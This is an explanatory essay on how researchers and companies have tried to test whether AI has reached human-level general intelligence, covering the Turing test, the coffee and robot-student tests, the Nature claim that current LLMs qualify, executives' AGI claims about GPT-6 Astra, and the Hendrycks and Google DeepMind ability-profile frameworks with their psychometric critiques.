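# Testing whether AI has reached human-level general intelligence

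## What the question means and how people have tried to test it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with the breadth of human mental ability. A chess program can only play chess, whereas an AGI could also pick up a new board game, plan a holiday and explain a tax form, as an ordinary adult can. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company had achieved it. Neither man named a test that Astra had passed, so people who disagreed about the claim could read the same results and have no way to settle who was right.

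Observers disagree about whether the two men had a definition of AGI in mind. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) found none in either statement. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Brockman relied on OpenAI's charter, which it paraphrased as "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase doesn't specify which humans, or what the systems must be smarter at. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that OpenAI had once expected a moment everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and conceded that it had not happened that way.

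### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud feared what would happen once factories and armies could run without people. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do any part of an industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples included organising a mine and planning a battle.

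The phrase came into wider use separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", was bound to cause arguments, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", had two drawbacks. It implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed unfair to a program as good at chess as Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the g factor, the common element that psychologists find in people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel admits that the word is too strong, since any real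 system will handle some kinds of problem better than others.

The term "artificial general intelligence" did not specify a level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), and a system could also be general but mediocre. Later definitions require very different levels of ability, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, collects several of them in *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five grades in 2023, the lowest of which, "emerging", only requires a system to match unskilled people at non-physical tasks. METR itself keeps the term for AI that could take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects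 that last months. A system could reach DeepMind's lowest grade years before it met METR's definition.

The standard for AGI can change even between one person's statements. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 Huang said AGI was already here, after an interviewer had proposed as the standard an AI that could build a technology business worth $1 billion. Roytburg noted in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) that Huang's September post did not mention this standard.

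### What a system can do, how it does it, and whether it is conscious

The dispute over AGI is about what systems can do. For a program that drafts a rental contract, that means asking whether a lawyer would accept the draft. Whether the program reasons from legal rules or continues familiar patterns of words is a separate question about how it works. Whether drafting feels like anything to the program is a question about consciousness, and settling the dispute over AGI would not answer it.

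Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say "AGI" either mean intelligence well beyond the human level or are really asking about souls and consciousness. Gubrud set consciousness aside in 1997 because a machine that could run factories and plan battles would upset the balance of power whether or not it was conscious, and his reasoning still holds.

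It is harder to exclude the question of how a system works. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores its memories in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or writes them down on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns and adapts to the person using it. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole Internet first. This objection is partly testable, because a system that needs far more examples than a person does may well fail where examples are scarce, and that failure would be a limit on what it can do. But a machine that does everything people do would be no less able for having read more.

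### The vocabulary of testing

An operational test has a stated procedure and a pass mark, so different people can run it and reach the same verdict. In a driving test, for example, the examiner has a route, a list of faults and a limit on how many the learner may commit, and a second examiner should usually reach the same result. No such test exists for AGI. Researchers mostly have benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. This score shows that Astra is extremely good at such problems, but there is no agreed score on a mathematics benchmark at which a system would count as generally intelligent.

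Interpreting a score in human terms requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same tasks under the same conditions. For example, if forty nurses sit the same exam as a model, with the same time limit and reference books, their average of 71% is a baseline. A baseline has to come from measured scores like these rather than a guess at what nurses would probably get. A percentile gives a position within such a group, so someone at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group. Percentiles depend heavily on who is in the group. A jogger at the 90th percentile of a town's adults might be near the bottom of the local running club.

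An AI agent is a system that takes actions toward a goal, such as opening files or clicking through websites, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an agent to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. He told Roytburg that it managed the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

A test result can depend as much on the harness, the software that gives a model tasks, memory and tools during the test, as on the model itself. On the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, an agent has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out their goals without written instructions. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the model Astra with two harnesses. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning from one request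 to the next. A score is therefore incomplete unless the harness is reported with it.

### Three early tests

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines think with a game, to avoid arguing over words. He wrote that if ordinary usage determined the meaning of "think", a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who sit apart from him, and tries to work out which is which. They ideally answer by teleprinter so that their voices don't reveal the answer. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

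That comparison is Turing's criterion for passing. People often cite five minutes of questioning and a figure of 70% instead, but *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machine imitation of individual people, points out that those numbers come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. Most modern versions of the test also drop the man and the woman, so the interrogator only has to say who is human.

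The Turing test measures whether a machine can converse like a human under questioning. Its great strength is that the interrogator may ask about anything, so a machine prepared for only one subject should fail. Language models have now passed it. Jones and Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), found that interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the model was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B also passed with such instructions.

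Two results suggest that the interrogators were not just guessing, which would have let any machine win about half its games. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won only 23% of the time, so the interrogators could spot a poor imitation. GPT-4.5 won more than half of its games, so interrogators picked it over the real human more often than not. They were presumably responding to a manner they associated with people, which the model showed more than the people did.

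That is also how a machine can pass for the wrong reason. Without the persona instructions, the same models did not pass robustly. Jones and Bergen answer that ELIZA's programmers deserve credit for its wins as well, and that developers could train the persona into a model permanently. Both points are reasonable, but a persona adds charm and typing habits, and it is hard to see how it would add any ability to reason or learn. Short games make passing even easier. *Who are you?* describes an experiment in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes and recognised the bot in only 60% of the games against one. Two minutes is too short to find out whether the other party could follow a lecture course or finish a week's work. A machine can also fail for the wrong reason. However capable it is, it loses if it truthfully says it is a machine or multiplies two long numbers in an instant.

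The coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, uses a household chore instead of conversation. A robot must enter an ordinary house it has never seen, find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and make a cup. This tests perception, movement and household common sense in a place nobody has prepared. The unfamiliar house matters most, but demonstrations tend to leave it out. In January 2024, the company Figure AI showed a humanoid robot operating a Keurig coffee maker, but the robot used only that one appliance and had learned the task from videos of people doing it.

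Even the full test would be narrow. *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence* (2021), which reviews proposals of this type, argues that success at a common human task would indicate intelligence, but not necessarily general intelligence. Failure may not be good evidence either, because the gripper could be at fault. A person who cannot use their hands would also fail, but that wouldn't show that they lacked general intelligence.

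The robot student test is the most demanding of the three. The machine has to register at a university, take classes, and pass the same assignments and exams as everyone else. This tests whether it can learn several subjects over months, meet deadlines, and follow an institution's rules. *A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) listed it and Turing's game among the tests that would suffice but that researchers seldom run, partly because they were too hard for the machines of the day and partly because they need people to administer them. The paper attributed the difficulty mainly to language, which all such tests require and which nobody then knew how to get a machine to learn. Six years later, machines can learn language, but running a degree course as an experiment is still expensive.

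If a model's training data already contained the textbook and last year's exam, it could get good grades through recall, but the test is meant to measure learning. A model could also fail because a registrar refused to enrol software, which would not be evidence about its intelligence.

These weaknesses all come from judging a machine by a small sample of its behaviour. People can judge one another this way because human abilities tend to come together. Someone who copes in a strange kitchen or gets through a degree can usually do a great deal else. With a machine, that inference needs its own evidence. Legg and Hutter pointed out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that IQ tests assume the person taking them is not just a collection of specialised algorithms for answering IQ questions. A machine could be exactly that, and get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything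 else. The natural remedy is a wider sample, either by counting the jobs machines can do, as the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed, or by combining many different tasks in one test. But as Legg and Hutter noted, somebody then has to decide what to include.

Four requirements recur in arguments over that choice. Breadth is competence across the whole range of mental work, without large gaps that a person would not have. Reliability is consistent success when someone repeats a task or changes it slightly. Transfer is using what was learned on some tasks to succeed on tasks of a different kind. Long-horizon agency is pursuing a goal over many steps, for hours or longer, without anyone stepping in to correct mistakes. It is also unclear which people to compare the machine with. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) observes that the leading companies' definitions could refer to the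 best human at each task, a human picked at random or the average of all humanity.

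## The view that current systems already qualify

Some researchers think today's best systems are already generally intelligent, and that people deny it only because they ask more of machines than of one another. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares current models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was far slower and less reliable than its successors, but engineers could already program it for many kinds of calculation. On this view, current models are likewise already general, and later AI will improve on them.

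*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in February, makes the fullest case that current systems already qualify. The four researchers work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science.

### Holding machines to the human standard

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They also assume that humans have general intelligence, so any standard that most people would fail must be too high.

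Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, lists what its four authors think general intelligence does not require. A system need not be perfect, since few people know even their own specialism perfectly, or able to do every cognitive task, since nobody is. It also need not work the way a human brain does or surpass people, which would make it superintelligent.

In their account, general intelligence requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means ability across areas such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means performing well in those areas rather than superficially. Both come in degrees. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. Their examples, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous,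 are a human being, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which doesn't.

The next step concerns evidence. Nobody looks inside another person's head to check that they understand. We infer it from how they talk, behave and solve problems, and we grow more confident as the evidence builds up. Chen and his co-authors want to judge machines in the same way, and they sort the evidence into three levels:

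- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues hold that the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, already meet the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't require the superhuman level, because hardly any human reaches it. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

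This reasoning works well against critics whose standards would also exclude people. Models sometimes invent facts, but people also confidently assert false memories. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn can play as well as one who took a year. The authors also suspect that companies' demands for perfect reliability or instant learning have more to do with profit than with intelligence.

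The chess example only covers skills that someone has already acquired, though. A new employee also has to learn the job reasonably quickly. And the three levels are not an operational test. Two examiners could disagree about whether the same model's practical reasoning was "competent", and the article sets no pass mark that would settle it.

### What the Turing test result supports

The best-known evidence for the Turing-test level is the experiment in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games, typically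 with eight messages each.

GPT-4.5 won 69% of its games in the student group and 76% in the Prolific group. The students could ask each other about campus life and still usually picked the machine as the human, so the result doesn't depend on one group being unusually easy to fool.

GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when it was given the persona of a nerdy 19-year-old who rarely writes more than five words at a time and doesn't know much about the world. With only a basic instruction to seem human, it won 36% of its games. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human.

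GPT-4o, a modern language model, was given no persona and won 21% of its games, slightly less than ELIZA's 23%. GPT-4o can do far more than ELIZA, so the win rate can't be a good measure of general ability. Jones and Bergen call the game a test of humanlikeness rather than a direct test of intelligence. The *Nature* argument therefore depends mostly on the expert level.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

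Seven months after the *Nature* article, two executives stated the same conclusion with much less argument. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

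According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Brockman supported his claim by stressing that Astra can operate a computer, moving through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. But he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report that Brockman, asked whether this was a formal declaration, replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". His statement is therefore a personal judgement, which a test result could hardly contradict.

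Jensen Huang put it more bluntly, writing on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and noted that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Next Web pointed out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and stood to sell it many more chips. Huang could still be right, but his financial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

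Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes that answer and agrees that Huang's post sounded like marketing. The consultancy still thinks AGI is here, at a low level of competence, and accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the standard towards superintelligence.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society checked Astra against the tests that researchers have proposed. It found results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 and on benchmarks of mathematics, computer use, software engineering and professional work. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, in which a system must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design.

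Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other abilities researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence. The society's survey of proposals includes Wozniak's coffee test, the robot student test, robotics and driving. It also includes ten varied tasks set by Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would consider success at eight of them strong evidence of generality.

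Astra cannot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen without a robot to control, and a missing result on a test like this should not count as a failure. Still, the direct results all come from work that a system can do through a computer. They are good evidence of wide ability in that kind of work, but ARC Prize itself said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

### Whether the same behaviour is equally good evidence

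Several critics deny that judging people by their behaviour justifies judging machines the same way. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, denies that people and language models are comparable black boxes. We take our idea of intelligence from human beings, and we don't fully know how their minds work. But engineers built language models and know that they work by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without assuming intelligence. He would want evidence of behaviour that it could not fully explain.

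That demand seems impossible to meet, because some mechanism accounts for anything a machine does, and the same is presumably true of a brain. If neuroscientists explained the brain completely, nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Knowing that a model predicts text also isn't enough to determine what it had to learn to predict well. Leon Bergen says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

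The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection in the discussion at Daily Nous. He imagines a gigantic look-up table that contains a suitable reply to anything a person might type. The table would perform perfectly but have no intelligence. Behaviour is therefore only evidence of intelligence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what else we know. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but should look more closely after learning that people are making convincing fakes.

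Maudlin grants that the table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real system could be one. His point about evidence still holds, even for someone who cares only about what machines can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that AI is likely to combine superhuman abilities with surprising errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single subject. If so, we can infer less about a machine's other abilities from a brilliant physics answer than we could about a person's. This weakens the *Nature* article's appealing point that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

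Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expects Astra to make surprising errors of this kind. He told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Chen and his co-authors could accept that prediction, since they only require a system to handle almost all cognitive tasks. It would take a long list of failures at ordinary tasks, rather than a single silly one, to refute them.

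### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects to the article's slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many people use "AGI" to mean "superintelligence", so the term brings to mind Commander Data from *Star Trek* even when a writer means something more modest. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, which machines may have in one sense and lack in another. The preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* objects that recent claims of success depend on changing what AGI has historically meant.

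The objection about superintelligence is mostly about connotations, because the paper explicitly says it doesn't mean superintelligence. The term's history is harder to reconcile with the paper's view, because Gubrud's original definition included tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, which require much more than answering expert questions.

Critics say that general intelligence needs a body. The article argues in response that people would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that this changes the standard. The alien may be intelligent, but the article had defined general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, and some of those involve movement. One possible reply is that moving is not a cognitive task, which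 would save the definition but leave out part of what people do.

Current models' lack of initiative is a harder problem for this view. The authors concede that the models don't form independent goals and usually act only when a user gives them a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source that answers accurately but only when asked. Will Conner, also commenting there, replies that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting to pursue them.

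The oracle comparison shows that something could be intelligent without initiative, but not that it could do almost all human cognitive tasks, because some of those tasks consist of noticing what needs doing. For example, a lifeguard who could answer any question about drowning but looked at the water only when asked would not be doing the job.

### One system or several

The evidence that "current AI" qualifies often comes from several different systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is impressive evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not show that Astra could have produced it.

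The *Nature* argument has a similar gap. Its Turing test result comes from GPT-4.5, and an olympiad medal won by another model would not show that GPT-4.5 could reason at that level. Generality requires a single system to have these abilities. If one sister speaks Korean and the other repairs engines, neither can explain an engine fault in Korean.

Defenders can reasonably reply that newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so Astra would probably pass the Turing test with suitable instructions. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment. A company could also combine several models behind one interface and call them a single system, which would be fair as long as the same combination took every test.

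## The view that every mental ability must reach human level

Chen and his co-authors allow a generally intelligent system to fail at a few cognitive tasks. Other researchers are stricter and require a machine to reach human level in every mental ability on a list taken from human psychology. By that standard, a model that wins mathematics medals but forgets each conversation when it ends isn't an AGI.

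Two groups have used this idea to propose a way of testing AI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) presents a scoring scheme and scores for two models. A team at Google DeepMind published a method in March 2026, but no scores.

### The well-educated adult

The first proposal has 33 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, who later dismissed Huang's announcement. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The comparison is with one educated person rather than the pooled knowledge of all educated people. The definition leaves out physical skill. It also leaves out economic value, since the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

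The list of abilities that count comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. For over a century, researchers have given people many mental tests and looked at which scores rise and fall together. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, so it makes sense to treat both as signs of one broader ability. Researchers find these groupings with a statistical method called factor analysis.

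The result is a three-level hierarchy, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering unrelated pairs of items, at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a list of 16 broad abilities that includes smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and his co-authors, including Kevin McGrew, who helped to develop the theory, use it to derive ten abilities that don't need a body. Each counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI by their definition.

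The ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, for example, are split into four for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. In a sample question about other people's beliefs, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket, the chips inside are mouldy, and the model must say whether she is likely to know about the mould. For adaptation, the examiner can use the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards by a rule that the examiner never states, such as matching colours, and hears only "right" or "wrong". Later the rule changes without warning.

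The paper describes tasks and gives examples, but examiners choose the actual questions and should use the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers. It also means that two examiners may arrive at different scores, as the paper acknowledges, so the scheme is only partly an operational test even though it has a pass mark.

### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

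Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

| Ability (10% each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
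| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Match a shape to its rotated copy | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; compare two rhythms | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage quickly; draw circles with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
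| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of GPT-5's gain over GPT-4 came from handling pictures and sound, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, explain where GPT-5 still fell short. It scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, compared with an average of 88.9% for people. Without internet access, it invented answers to obscure factual questions more than 30% of the time. It read and wrote much faster than people but was slow with some images, sounds and computer tasks.

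Hendrycks and his co-authors consider the zero for storing long-term memories the most important score. Neither model's weights changed after training, so a new session started with no memory of the last one. Users can work around this by pasting old conversations into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks's group calls these workarounds "capability contortions" because a strength in one ability covers for a weakness in another. They argue that a long context is expensive and fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

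Brockman considers it a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or on a scratchpad, and his view would lead to a different score. The line between an ability and a workaround is also hard to draw. GPT-5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, which uses its skill with text to support its logic, and it still earns points for reasoning under the paper's scoring. It seems fairer to judge a workaround by how well it works. A model has the ability that matters if its notes let it learn a new job over a month as well as a person would, but not if the notes become useless after a week.

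These results are from 2025, and nobody seems to have published scores for later models on the same scheme. In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which argues against letting strong scores offset weak ones, covers newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro but scores them on 17 other benchmarks. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 table.

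The 57% therefore doesn't show how Astra would do. Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, expected in October 2025 that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps and that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. He gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a repost of the Khoja and Hiscott article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

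### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also starts from human psychology. It argues that earlier schemes, including the one by Hendrycks and his co-authors, miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with real people. Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel, is a co-author.

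Eight of the ten faculties on the team's list are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as noticing that an answer is a guess. Executive functions include planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches. The last two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but the team would measure it across all the faculties.

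An evaluation has three stages:

1. Examiners test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks vary in format and difficulty and stay private so that no system can train on them, and an independent party audits both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States.
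3. For each faculty, the examiners work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten results make up its cognitive profile.

The paper illustrates this with three hypothetical profiles. A system below the human median in at least one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten matches at least half the sample on each and should do well in many situations. A system that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although the authors would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

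Most people wouldn't meet the second profile, which requires being above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion must be higher. Probably nobody alive would meet the third profile. If Chen and his co-authors are right that a fair standard can't exclude most people, that is a reason not to make either profile the pass mark, and the DeepMind paper doesn't do so.

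Burnell and his co-authors gave no scores for real systems because they thought the necessary tests didn't exist yet. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition on the data science website Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes for building such tests. It covered the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

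One winning entry for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple games that zxsimon describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, a player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes midway. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, once wrote that starting a farm had been a critical mistake because the farm could no longer be ready in time, but kept building it. Five people tried the games and found them trivial.

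That is a clever test of whether a player can abandon a failing plan. But five people are far from a representative sample, and zxsimon admits that nothing yet links success in these games to success in real work. The competition was meant to produce tests, and no full profile of any real system seems to have been published.

### A total or a profile

A percentage makes progress easy to follow and sets a clear endpoint. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hide a serious gap, since a system could score 90% overall but zero for memory storage. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores beside the total. DeepMind's profile avoids this problem because it has no total, but two people could look at the same profile and disagree about whether the system was an AGI.

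The two groups also treat tools differently. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and would judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information over time, whatever the mechanism. A model that takes excellent notes could therefore get a zero for storage under the other group's scheme and a good result for memory under theirs. Burnell's team recognises that allowing tools can go too far, since a history quiz no longer measures what a model remembers if the model can search the internet during it.

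The percentage scheme also gives hearing as much weight as reasoning, so a deaf professor could never reach 100%, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence. The DeepMind team, by contrast, says a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

### Whether human categories suit machines

Both proposals assume that abilities identified in people are sensible to measure in a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is a mistake unless researchers first check that the tests work on machines. They compare it to strapping a heart monitor to a robot arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the five authors, also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, so a researcher can take this worry seriously and still see some use in the scores.

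Their argument depends on how psychologists get from an answer to an ability. In the usual model, a person's score on question *i* is

X<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub> + λ<sub>i</sub>ξ + ε<sub>i</sub>

where ξ is the hidden ability, λ<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the question reflects that ability, α<sub>i</sub> is a fixed starting level for the question, and ε<sub>i</sub> is noise. Researchers estimate these values from the answers of many people. A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores can mean different things.

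Repeating ten digits backwards, for example, is a good test of a person's working memory because the digits are gone once the examiner has read them out. A language model still has the digits in its input, so λ<sub>i</sub> might be close to zero for the model, and a perfect answer would reveal very little about its memory.

Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, a test of spatial working memory, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same box needlessly. Eleven people scored 0.88 out of 1 on the hard picture version. They scored about 0.98 overall when they could see a record of their moves, so remembering was the difficult part for them. The models always had the record,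 yet several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. GPT-5's score on pictures rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information.

GPT-5's lower score on that test thus came from trouble with pictures, though an examiner might easily have mistaken it for poor working memory. The card-sorting results also call for caution. GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation in the 2025 table, but Haznitrama and colleagues found that their ten models, including GPT-5, did best at card sorting. The human samples were tiny, so the comparison with people is rough. The effect of adding text is harder to dismiss because it was measured with the same model on the same task.

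A related objection is that the CHC categories reflect how abilities vary among people, and abilities may vary differently among models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in their scores, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people. Part of the reason is that newer models are better than older ones at everything. In a similar analysis of models released from late 2024 onwards, the share dropped to 64%, but that analysis included only four models.

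*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Burnell, now the lead author of DeepMind's framework, found three separate abilities among 29 language models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. This isn't strong evidence against a list of ten abilities, because text benchmarks don't test whether a model can hear or remember things from last week, so they can't show whether those abilities are separate.

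Some researchers would rather derive the categories of ability from the models' own results, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) proposes. This may not solve the problem, because models also differ from one another. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a prompt designed to measure uncertainty in one model may measure another's policy on refusing requests. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes dropping hidden abilities and instead measuring performance across a wide and changing range of tasks. Somebody would still have to choose the tasks, a difficulty Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007.

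Burnell and his co-authors reply that the faculties on their list describe what a system can do, not how it does it. They expect to revise the list, since some human faculties may not matter for machines, and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. This is a good answer for comparing machines with people. If most adults can learn a card game on Monday and still play it on Friday, and a machine can't, the machine falls short of them whether or not "memory" is the right name for anything inside it.

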